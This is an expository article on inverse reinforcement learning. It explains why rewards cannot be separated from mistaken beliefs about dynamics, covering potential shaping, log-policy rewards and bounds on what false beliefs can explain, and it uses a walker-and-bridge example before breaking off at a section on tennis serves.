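# Ambiguity between mistaken world models and rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

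## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it assumes about beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward, a numerical score for each thing an agent might do, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue in tasks where nobody can write one by hand. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference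 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer preferences from observed choices, such as which jobs workers take or when a bus depot replaces an engine.

Both fields face the same problem. People's actions depend on both what they want and what they expect those actions to bring about, but an observer sees only the combined effect.

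### The ingredients

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose choices are recorded, and the *learner* is the algorithm or analyst that infers a reward from those choices. The demonstrator acts in a Markov decision process. At each step, she takes an action a in a state s and moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. Her *reward* r(s,a) is the immediate value to her of taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now. Her *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that she takes each action in each state, and the learner can observe it if the record is long enough.

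The *true dynamics*, written p(s'|s,a), are the actual probabilities of the next state. The *believed dynamics*, written b(s'|s,a), are the probabilities the demonstrator uses to plan. Many treatments use the same probabilities for both. For example, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses a single transition distribution to generate the demonstrator's path and to compute the values that guide her actions. We use separate symbols here because b may differ from p. An *environment* is a set of states and actions with its true dynamics, but without a reward.

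For example, suppose a walker goes home each evening by a bridge or a road. The road always gets her home late, which is worth 0 to her. If the bridge is open, it gets her home early, which is worth u. If it is closed, she has to turn back and gets home late. She believes the bridge is open with probability q, and she has to choose her route at a fork before she can see the bridge. There are three states (the fork, home early and home late), and q is her believed dynamics.

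### The soft-optimal model

To infer reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how reward produces behaviour. The usual model in this literature assumes that the demonstrator chooses well but not perfectly. She is *soft-optimal*, meaning that she picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Three equations define this model.

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

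V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the *soft value* of the state. The second equation is a softened maximum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that V(s) is at least the highest Q in the state and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but when γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. Kang proves that repeated substitution from any starting values converges to it.

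Beliefs enter through the expectation in the first equation. The demonstrator averages over what she thinks will happen, so E[V(s')] is the sum of b(s'|s,a)·V(s') over all next states. The true dynamics p determine where she ends up, but they affect her choice only insofar as her beliefs track them.

Researchers explain the randomness in a demonstrator's choices in two ways. In machine learning, they usually add a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random (its entropy), which, in Gleave and Toyer's account, lets them model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists say that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. She takes the best action given her passing inclinations, which she knows and the observer does not. If these inclinations follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are the same under both accounts. Kang proves that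 the two accounts yield identical equations and that no record of states and actions could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy, but the choice between the accounts matters little for the inference problem.

The equations above also assume a noise scale of 1. The general form divides Q by this scale, and as the scale approaches zero, the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best action. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, so the learner can't infer how strongly she cares. With the noise scale fixed, a soft-optimal demonstrator who cares more chooses worse actions less often, so Gleave and Toyer's corresponding theorem for soft-optimal policies has no such multiplier.

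The walker's trip is short, so we set γ = 1. We also assume that neither route has any worth in itself, so r = 0 for both actions at the fork. The walker has no choices left to make at home, so the soft values of arriving early and arriving late are u and 0. The road therefore has Q = 0, and the bridge has Q = q·u + (1 − q)·0 = q·u. By the third equation, the log-odds of choosing the bridge over the road are the difference between these Q values, q·u.

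Suppose the learner sees her take the bridge on 73.1% of evenings. The odds are 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.72 to 1, and the logarithm of that is 1. So q·u = 1, and there the information stops. Writing each pair as (q, u), all of these fit the record exactly:

- (1, 1): she is sure that the bridge is open, and being early is worth a little to her.
- (0.5, 2): she thinks it is a coin toss, and being early is worth twice as much.
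- (0.1, 10): she expects to find it closed nine times in ten, and being early is worth so much that she usually tries anyway.

More evenings of data would give a more precise estimate of the 73.1% but would not help us choose between the pairs. The same ambiguity exists in any environment, for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

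A quantity is *identified* when the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it, or only values that differ by a stated set of changes that seem harmless. In the walker's case, the product q·u is identified, but q and u individually are not.

Rawat and Rust show how general the difficulty is by counting unknowns. With ten states and two actions in each, a policy has ten free numbers, one per state. A reward has twenty, and believed dynamics have another 180, because each of the twenty state-action pairs needs nine free probabilities. The learner would therefore have to infer 200 unknowns from the ten numbers in the policy.

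Suppose someone hands over the 180, so that the learner knows exactly what the demonstrator believes. Twenty unknown rewards still face ten observed numbers, and the gap has a precise form, *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

with the expectation again under the demonstrator's beliefs. The policy stays as it was. To see why, guess that the new long-run values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and the new soft values V(s) − Φ(s), and put the guess into the first equation. The shaping adds γE[Φ(s')], the new soft values take away γE[Φ(s')], and what remains is Q(s,a) − Φ(s), as guessed. The second equation holds too, because subtracting the same number from every Q in a state lowers the softened maximum by that number. In the third equation Φ(s) then cancels.

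*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the idea and proved it for perfectly optimal policies. It also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. Kang gives the matching result for soft-optimal policies, which he traces to earlier work in economics. When the dynamics and discount factor are known, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. This accounts for the ten missing numbers, since Φ has one value for each state.

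Suppose the walker's beliefs are known, with q = 0.5, and u = 2. If Φ is 2 for the state of being home early and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward gives her 0.5 × 2 = 1 for stepping onto the bridge and 2 − 2 = 0 for being home early. With this reward, she likes stepping onto the bridge and doesn't mind when she gets home. Under either reward, she takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings.

The two women choose differently once their beliefs change. If both are certain that the bridge is open tonight, the one who wants to be early takes it with probability 88.1%, and the one who loves the bridge takes it with probability 73.1%. If both are certain that it is closed, the first is indifferent, at 50%, while the second still sets off for it with probability 73.1%. Rawat and Rust make the general point that shaped rewards that agree under one set of transition probabilities give different behaviour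 under another.

Gleave and Toyer's theorem that potential shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy under *all* dynamics seems to contradict this, but their reward may also depend on the next state, r(s,a,s'). The bonus of 2 then arrives only on evenings when the walker gets home early, so its expected value rises and falls with q. A reward of the form r(s,a) has to average over next states in advance, which fixes the bonus at its expected value for q = 0.5 and makes the beliefs part of the reward.

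Economists commonly remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, often setting it to zero. Kang calls this a normalization that doesn't restrict preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The walker example supports both views. Only one action is available at home, so an analyst who assigns zero reward to the road, being home late and being home early must attribute the whole effect to the bridge, and infers that the walker likes the bridge itself. This reward fits the 73.1% perfectly, but if the walker really wants to be early, it gives a wrong forecast for every change in the bridge's reliability. From here on, the example assumes that the routes have no value in themselves and that being late is worth 0. This removes the shaping ambiguity and leaves only the ambiguity between q and u.

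### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

A learner that already has the policy doesn't always need to infer rewards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones is crucial for understanding what she wants, but not fundamentally important for imitating her, as long as they help the imitation.

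Helping someone belongs with the second aim, because help usually means doing something the person has not done herself. Suppose the bridge closes permanently, and a helper has to decide whether to send the walker a taxi. The taxi is certain to get her home early, at a cost worth 3 to her. Her only other option is the road, which is worth 0.

| Belief q | Worth of being early u | Takes the bridge, as observed | Takes it if sure that it is open | Net worth of the taxi, bridge shut |
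|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | −1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | +7 |

A perfect copy of her behaviour is only the third column, which has no bearing on the taxi, so the helper needs u. A copy would also help her poorly because it would repeat any mistakes she makes.

Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The rate has hardly varied, so past behaviour contains almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and used these to predict how owners would respond to tax rates that nobody had tried.

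### The correct-beliefs assumption

The learner could settle the walker's case by finding out either number independently. Sometimes the reward is easier to find out. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players in which the researchers take the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they then infer what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve. Outside games, the reward is seldom defined this clearly, and it is what the learner is trying to infer.

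Inverse reinforcement learning therefore usually assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, meaning that the believed dynamics equal the true dynamics, b = p. Economists call this *correct-beliefs assumption* rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as "a strong identifying assumption". Much of the machine learning literature doesn't name it, because the notation includes only one set of transition probabilities.

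Assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs b match the true dynamics p is convenient because the learner can measure the dynamics but can't directly observe the beliefs. With enough recorded transitions, it can estimate p as closely as it likes, substitute the estimate for b, and infer the reward as though it had observed the beliefs. If the assumption is false, the result is *misspecification*, a difference between how the learner assumes choices arise and how they actually do. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in practically every application to people, because the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is so complicated, and ask how much of it the inference can tolerate.

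In the walker example, the learner records how often the bridge is open and assumes that the walker's belief matches that frequency. If the bridge is open on half of all evenings, the learner sets q = 0.5 and infers that being early is worth u = 2 to her. This is correct if she also believes the chance is one half. If she believes it is one in ten, being early is worth 10 to her, and the learner could not detect the error from its records or her choices.

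## Constructing a reward that fits any behaviour under any assumed dynamics

Whatever a demonstrator believes about what her actions cause, we can write down a reward that makes her policy soft-optimal under those beliefs, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. The ambiguity in the walker's choices therefore arises in every other environment too.

### The log-policy reward

The reward is the logarithm of the policy itself:

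r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

We can check this reward by substituting it into the three equations of the soft-optimal model and guessing that the soft value V is 0 in every state.

- Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ E[0] = log π(a|s)
- V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as guessed
- exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s)

The equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so the guess is that solution. The believed dynamics enter in one place, the expectation in the first line, and there they average a lot of zeros. Any set of probabilities averages zeros to zero. The same reward therefore works whether the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, slightly off or absurd. She acts as if nothing that happens next makes any difference to her. (With a noise scale of λ instead of 1, the reward becomes λ log π.)

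For the walker, the log-policy reward is −0.31 for the bridge, −1.31 for the road and 0 at home, where she takes her only available action with probability 1. The two routes differ by 1, which gives odds of 2.72 to 1 for the bridge at every value of q. This is the same reward as that of the woman who likes stepping onto the bridge, with 1.31 subtracted from both routes. It violates the assumption that the routes have no worth in themselves. We drop that assumption for now to see how much depended on it.

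Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove this result as a lemma in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* and call log π a "pseudo-reward". Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator", one that is always available and always fits perfectly.

### Every reward that fits, once the dynamics are fixed

Suppose the learner makes the correct-beliefs assumption and takes the true dynamics p as the demonstrator's beliefs. The log-policy reward still fits, and so do many others. Choose any function W that assigns a number to each state, and set

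r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + W(s) − γ E_p[W(s')]

This time, guess that V(s) = W(s).

- Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + W(s) − γ E_p[W(s')] + γ E_p[W(s')] = log π(a|s) + W(s)
- V(s) = log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(W(s)) = W(s) + log 1 = W(s), as guessed
- exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s)

Every reward that produces the policy π under p is given by the formula above for some W. Let r be such a reward and V its soft value. Rearranging the model's third equation gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), and rearranging the first gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E_p[V(s')]. Substituting the expression for Q into the one for r gives the formula with W = V.

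So W is the soft value. A learner who knew W could calculate the reward exactly, but the policy contains no information about W. The rewards in the family differ by potential shaping, and the log-policy reward is the member with W = 0. The proof doesn't require p to be the true dynamics, so replacing p with any believed dynamics b in the formula gives every reward that fits under b.

In the walker's case, keep the road and being late at 0, let u be the worth of being early as before, and let c be the worth to her of stepping onto the bridge. The family then reduces to c + q·u = 1. Some of its members are not the sort of person one first imagines:

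| Belief q | Worth of being early u | Worth of the bridge itself c | The walker it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | wants to be early |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | likes the bridge and doesn't mind when she gets home |
| 0.5 | 10 | −4 | dreads the bridge but badly wants to be early |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | loves the bridge and would rather be late |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | badly wants to be early and expects to fail |
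| 0 | any number | 1 | is sure that the bridge is closed and walks to it anyway |

All six take the bridge on 73.1% of evenings. Four of them have the same belief but disagree about whether being early is good or bad.

Economists found this result first. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who used the random-inclinations account of choice in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the form given here, for agents with an entropy bonus, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They acknowledge that Magnac and Thesmar have a similar result with a different source of randomness. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) say more bluntly, in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch rediscovered the economists' condition.

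Later restatements mostly widen the setting. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the family for tasks with a fixed end, where the policy, the reward and W may all change from one step to the next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. It adds a second freedom, since the reward can be anything in situations that never arise under the policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that one environment identifies the reward only partially. It picks one member of the family by least squares and bounds the error in estimating that member from limited data. The bound does not measure how close that member is to what the demonstrator wants.

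### What the log-policy reward gets right

The log-policy reward is more useful than its simplicity suggests. Rearranging the equations for a demonstrator with true reward r and soft value V gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

The logarithm of the policy is thus the immediate reward plus the value she expects from what follows, minus the value of her current state. This quantity, called the *advantage* of an action in reinforcement learning, combines her reward for the action with her expectations about where it leads.

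Even with its extra terms, log π is enough to compare policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, because the extra terms cancel along any path. A step from s to s' adds γV(s') − V(s) on average, and the next step adds γ times the same expression one state further on, which cancels the γV(s'). Only −V at the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. With q = 0.5 and u = 2, always taking the bridge is worth 1 to the walker and always taking the road is worth 0. Under log π they are worth −0.31 and −1.31, so the difference is still 1.

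The same paper shows that log π also predicts what she would do if someone took away some of her options. It fails if the dynamics change, because the cancellation requires the comparison to use the probabilities she planned with. This matters for a mistaken demonstrator even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose the walker has q = 0.1 and u = 10, but the bridge is actually open on half of all evenings. Always taking the bridge is then worth 5 more to her than always taking the road. Under the log-policy reward, the difference is still 1, which is what she *expects* to gain.

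Some learning algorithms produce log π as a by-product. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method of Fu and colleagues, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from those of an artificial agent, while the agent learns to make its moves indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. Kang shows that if training reaches its ideal end point in a deterministic environment, the score inside the classifier equals log π exactly. Turning the score into a reward takes a separate argument, which Kang finds needs four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states connect to one another in a suitable way, and training reaches the ideal end point. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

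Cao and colleagues also observe that older methods, which score a whole path by adding up its rewards, implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic compared with a soft-optimal one, as if W were the same everywhere.

### Perfectly optimal behaviour

A demonstrator who always takes the single best action gives every other action a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action is finite and still fits the behaviour.

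With this *indicator reward*, following the observed policy earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because the reward is never above 1. If the demonstrator deviates, she gets 0 at that step and at most 1 at each later step, so her total is lower. The observed policy is therefore the only optimal policy. This holds under all dynamics, because the argument doesn't depend on where any action leads. Cao and colleagues allow any positive number in place of 1, but it should be the same in every state. Otherwise, she might give up a small reward now to reach a state with a large one.

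A constant reward is an even simpler solution, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. But it gives no reason to expect the observed behaviour over any other. Researchers can exclude it by requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than its rivals. Ng and Russell's original method goes further and looks for the reward that separates the observed policy from the others most clearly. Neither requirement excludes the indicator reward, under which every rival action falls short by exactly 1. Their method does exclude it, but by restricting rewards to those that depend only on the state.

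Assuming soft-optimality is enough to rule out the constant reward, since a walker with that reward would take each route half the time, and this one doesn't. The assumption never rules out the log-policy reward, because every policy is soft-optimal for the reward given by its own logarithm.

### Counting the unknowns

The earlier count for ten states works the same way for three, and the smaller case shows how large the set of solutions is. With two actions in each state, the policy supplies 3 numbers, while the reward has 6 unknowns and the dynamics have 12. That makes 18 unknowns and 3 observations. (The general formula in Rawat and Rust gives 22 unknowns here, since it includes the discount factor and follows other conventions for the rest.)

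This count only suggests that solutions exist, since three equations in eighteen unknowns have no solution if they contradict each other. The family of rewards proves that solutions do exist, because we can choose the 12 numbers in the dynamics and the 3 values of W freely, and the formula then gives the 6 rewards. The pairs of belief and reward that fit the policy exactly therefore form a 15-dimensional set, so the observations removed only 3 of the original 18 dimensions. Measuring the dynamics and assuming that the demonstrator knows them removes another 12, which leaves the 3 dimensions of the shaping ambiguity.

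### Probability and utility in a single choice

Decision theorists encountered the same problem long before there were algorithms for it. In a one-step choice under uncertainty, an option's value is a sum with one term for each possible state of the world, equal to that state's probability times its utility. A term with probability 0.2 and utility 5 contributes as much as one with probability 0.5 and utility 2.

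This works for all the terms at once. Let P(ω) be the agent's probability that the world is in condition ω, and let P' be any other set of probabilities that is positive wherever P is. Multiply the utility of everything that might happen in ω by P(ω)/P'(ω). Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so every option keeps its value, and an agent with the new probabilities and utilities makes the same choices. An observer can therefore infer at most the products from the agent's choices, not the separate probabilities and utilities.

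Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability nevertheless derives a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences. It can do so because it assumes, in effect, that a prize has the same utility whatever the state of the world. Under that assumption, we can infer a person's beliefs from the bets she prefers. For example, if the walker is indifferent between a bet that wins her a theatre ticket if the bridge is open tonight and one that wins her the same ticket if a fair coin lands heads, then q = 0.5.

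But suppose that the ticket is of little use to her unless she gets home early, so it is worth nine times as much to her on evenings when the bridge is open. If q = 0.1, a ticket that pays out when the bridge is open has an expected worth of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The coin toss is independent of the bridge, so a ticket that pays out on the coin has an expected worth of 0.5 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9. She is indifferent between the two tickets, just like a woman who thinks the bridge is open half the time, even though she believes it is open only one time in ten.

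Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man would get little pleasure from money if she died, so he will prefer to bet on her survival, and his bets will make him look more confident that she will survive than he is. Edi Karni has since argued that Savage's assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world is a convention which choices between bets can't confirm, and that the probabilities it singles out need not be the ones the person actually holds.

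The walker's pairs (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 10) show the same trade-off between probability and utility. Inverse reinforcement learning adds more steps, which introduce W.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The construction relies on letting the reward depend on the action. It can fail if the reward is a function of the state alone, r(s) rather than r(s,a).

The simplest case where state-only rewards fail is when two actions have the same consequences. Suppose the learner assumes that the walker is certain the bridge is closed, so q = 0 and both routes get her home late. A state-only reward gives her the same amount at the fork whichever way she turns, and the same amount afterwards. The two routes then have equal Q values and she must choose each half the time, so no state-only reward can explain why she takes one of them 73.1% of the time.

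The general condition follows from the family. For the reward to be the same for every action in a state, the differences in log π have to come entirely from the differences in what the actions lead to:

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ (E_p[W(s')|s,a] − E_p[W(s')|s,a₀])

Here a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some W satisfies this equation for all states and actions. At the fork, the equation becomes 1 = q·(W(early) − W(late)), which has a solution for every q except 0.

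The restriction is stronger than that single exception suggests, because the walker has only one decision to make. Three states with two actions each give three equations, one per state, in three unknown values of W. Adding the same number to every value of W doesn't change the right-hand side, so there are effectively only two unknowns. For any given dynamics, then, state-only rewards can explain almost none of the possible policies. The data can therefore refute a learner's joint assumption of accurate beliefs and a state-only reward, but could never refute the log-policy reward.

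A refutation could mean that her beliefs are wrong, or that she cares about actions after all. If the learner is free to choose the beliefs, it can always avoid refutation. It can pick one state as the prize, set W to some large number K there and 0 elsewhere, and suppose that the demonstrator believes each action changes her chance of reaching the prize by an amount proportional to the action's log π divided by K. If K is large enough, these are all valid probabilities, and the equation holds for every state and action. So a state-only reward can explain any policy under *some* beliefs, and the restriction rules out only certain pairs of belief and reward, not any behaviour.

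When a state-only reward fits under known dynamics, the learner can often identify it up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition, along with a counterexample that the walker can illustrate. Suppose she alternates between being at the fork each evening and at home each night. Adding c to the reward at the fork and subtracting c/γ from the reward at home, whether she arrives early or late, doesn't change her choices, because each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it. The learner therefore can't tell whether she would rather be at the fork or at home. The ambiguity goes away if the states don't split into alternating groups like this and the actions vary enough in where they lead.

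### Whether log π is a motive

A natural objection is that the log-policy reward explains nothing. Under this reward, the walker takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings because she values it exactly enough to take it that often. The reward only restates her recorded choice frequencies as logarithms, which would not satisfy anyone who asked what she wants.

I think the objection is largely right, but the log-policy reward does have some content. It implies that she will behave the same way whatever she believes, even if she knows that the bridge is closed. Most people would change their route, so a learner who watched her after a closure could reject this reward. The learner can't reject it using a record from only one environment and one set of beliefs.

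Rewards for actions are sometimes correct. Some people cross bridges for the view, and some keep a promise because they made it, whatever the consequences. Such people value the act itself, so a learner designed never to reward actions would have to attribute their behaviour to a consequence they are not seeking.

More importantly, excluding log π doesn't solve the original problem, because the log-policy reward is only the quickest way to prove that the ambiguity exists. The pairs (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 10) all describe a woman with an ordinary wish to get home early, and none of them merely redescribes her behaviour. Whether to send her a taxi still depends on which pair is correct.

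A restriction on reward is therefore useful only if it rules out some *beliefs*, meaning that no permitted reward fits the behaviour under them. The standard restrictions differ a good deal in how far they do this.

Any assumed dynamics can still fit the behaviour after the learner normalizes the reward. Setting the reward of one action in each state to zero excludes log π as the reward, unless the demonstrator always takes that action. But Kang proves that, for each choice of dynamics, exactly one reward that fits the behaviour meets this condition. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the same for a broader class of normalizations, in which the learner fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

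Limiting the reward to a few *features* is a stronger restriction. For example, the learner might assume that the reward is a weighted sum of journey time and distance, and estimate only the two weights. Rawat and Rust note that when the beliefs are known, this can identify the reward if there are fewer weights than free numbers in the policy. With three states, two actions and two weights, the possible rewards can generate only a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of policies for any one belief, so a typical policy will be inconsistent with a typical belief. However, the learner has to know the features in advance. If the walker also cares about the view, a model that omits it will either fail to fit or wrongly attribute its effect to journey time.

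A deadline can also help identify the reward. Suppose that the task ends after a fixed number of steps, that the learner knows what each final state is worth, and that the reward doesn't change with time. On the last step, the demonstrator's choices depend only on the immediate reward and the known final values. On earlier steps, they also depend on what she expects to come later. Comparing the two separates immediate reward from expected future reward, and Cao and colleagues prove that under known dynamics this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that she can reach every state and her actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. This usually rules out the log-policy reward, because her policy changes as the deadline approaches and a reward that copied it would have to change too. A deadline doesn't help in the walker example, because she makes only one decision.

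The tightest restriction on the reward is to fix it completely and vary only the beliefs about the dynamics. This can fit far fewer behaviours than varying the reward can, because beliefs must be probabilities, whereas rewards can be any numbers.

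## What false beliefs can explain when the reward is fixed

Suppose the learner is given the walker's reward and must infer her beliefs. If being early is worth u = 0.5 to her, the log-odds that she takes the bridge are 0.5q. Since q is at most 1, she takes the bridge on at most 62.2% of evenings, even if she is certain that it is open. No belief about the bridge can explain the observed 73.1%, because that rate requires q·u = 1, and therefore u of at least 1.

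The log-policy reward fits any behaviour under any beliefs, but once the reward is fixed, no belief can explain some behaviour, because even the most favourable belief about an action can only make the best outcome certain.

### The largest effect a belief can have

The same reasoning gives a bound for larger environments. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, max r − min r, and suppose that every state offers the same n actions. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of a sum of n exponentials, so

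V(s) ≤ log n + max r + γ max V

V(s) ≥ log n + min r + γ min V

We apply the first line to the state with the highest soft value and the second to the state with the lowest. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the log n terms and gives max V − min V ≤ R + γ(max V − min V), so max V − min V ≤ R/(1 − γ).

The log-odds between two actions a and a' are the difference between their Q values:

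r(s,a) − r(s,a') + γ(E_b[V(s')|s,a] − E_b[V(s')|s,a'])

The rewards differ by at most R. The two expectations are averages of V, so they differ by at most R/(1 − γ), whatever the demonstrator believes. The log-odds are therefore at most R + γR/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

(max r − min r)/(1 − γ)

With a reward range of 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound on the log odds is 2, so the odds are at most 7.39 to 1. With two actions, no belief can explain choosing one of them more than 88.1% of the time. A demonstrator who chooses one action 95% of the time either has a wider range of rewards or doesn't choose in the way the model assumes.

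Some beliefs reach the bound exactly. Suppose one action earns the highest reward now and, she believes, takes her to a state where she will earn the highest reward forever. The other action earns the lowest reward and condemns her to the lowest reward forever. (If some states offer more actions than others, the bound is looser, because a soft-optimal demonstrator values having options. The walker has two actions at the fork and one at home, and her γ is 1, so we had to work out her limit directly.)

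We can also test whether *any* belief fits a particular policy and reward. In the soft-optimal model, γE_b[V(s')] equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − r(s,a). An average of V can take any value between its minimum and its maximum, since the demonstrator can believe that an action leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. So a fitting belief exists if and only if some choice of V satisfies

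γ min V ≤ log π(a|s) + V(s) − r(s,a) ≤ γ max V

for every state and action.

The simple bound excludes little when the demonstrator is patient. With a reward range of R = 1, it allows her to choose an action with a probability of up to 99.3% at γ = 0.8 and over 99.99% at γ = 0.9. The bound is more useful when she seems to choose an action with a lower immediate reward. Her expectations about the future can add at most γR/(1 − γ) to the log-odds, which is 1 in the example with γ = 0.5. In that example, if an action's immediate reward is lower than the alternative's by the full range of 1, no belief can make her choose it more than half the time.

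### Perfectly optimal demonstrators

These limits depend on the noise scale. With a scale of λ instead of 1, the bound is R/(λ(1 − γ)), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The learner therefore has to know how noisy her choices are as well as what she wants.

For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the limit can disappear. If the reward depends only on the state and isn't constant, false beliefs can rationalize any policy that always takes the same action in each state. Suppose the demonstrator believes that her chosen action always leads to the state with the highest reward, and that every other action leads to the state with the lowest. Under these beliefs, her chosen action is better than any other by γR, so her policy is strictly optimal.

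When rewards depend on actions, there is again some limit on what false beliefs can explain. If the discount factor γ is below 0.5, the most the agent can hope to gain later, γR/(1 − γ), is less than the full range of reward, R, so no belief can justify giving up R now. The asymmetry between rewards and beliefs thus rests on evidence about how often she chooses each action and how much immediate reward she gives up by choosing it.

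### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

Within these limits, knowing the reward helps a good deal. If u = 2 and the walker is sure that the road gets her home late, the learner can infer from the 73.1% that q = 0.5. If the learner doesn't know what she believes about the road, it can infer only the difference between the two chances of getting home early, which is 0.5 whether she puts them at 0.5 for the bridge and 0 for the road or at 0.9 and 0.4. In the environment with ten states and two actions, even with the reward known, the learner has only ten observed numbers from which to infer 180 beliefs.

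The learner can get more numerical information by varying the reward. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes an agent who wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter controls how likely each of its values is. As she raises the probability of one value, an optimal agent switches treatments at the point where both have the same expected utility. The experimenter knows the utility, so she can set the two expected utilities equal and solve for the agent's estimates of how well the treatments work.

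A toll on the bridge would also let us infer q for a perfectly optimal walker. She stops using the bridge when the toll exceeds q·u, so if u = 2 and she stops at a toll worth 1, then q = 0.5.

Laboratory experiments can come close to fixing the reward by paying for correct answers. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which subjects saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. The subjects knew what was in each cage and how likely the experimenters were to pick it. In some experiments, subjects had to say which cage the balls came from, and many could earn $10 or $20 for a correct answer. Mu and colleagues inferred the subjects' beliefs by fitting a logit model, which has the same form of noisy choice as the soft-optimal model.

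A significant share of subjects gave too much weight either to the sample or to the initial odds. Yet on average, the subjects' chance of being right was more than 96% of a perfect reasoner's. A mistaken belief lowers that chance only if it changes the subject's answer, and lowers it only a little if the two cages are almost equally likely. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of accurate beliefs when mistaken beliefs have little effect on performance.

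### Serving in professional tennis

Professional tennis has a known reward, winning the game. One player serves for the whole game and, on each point, can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, using data from the Match Charting Project.

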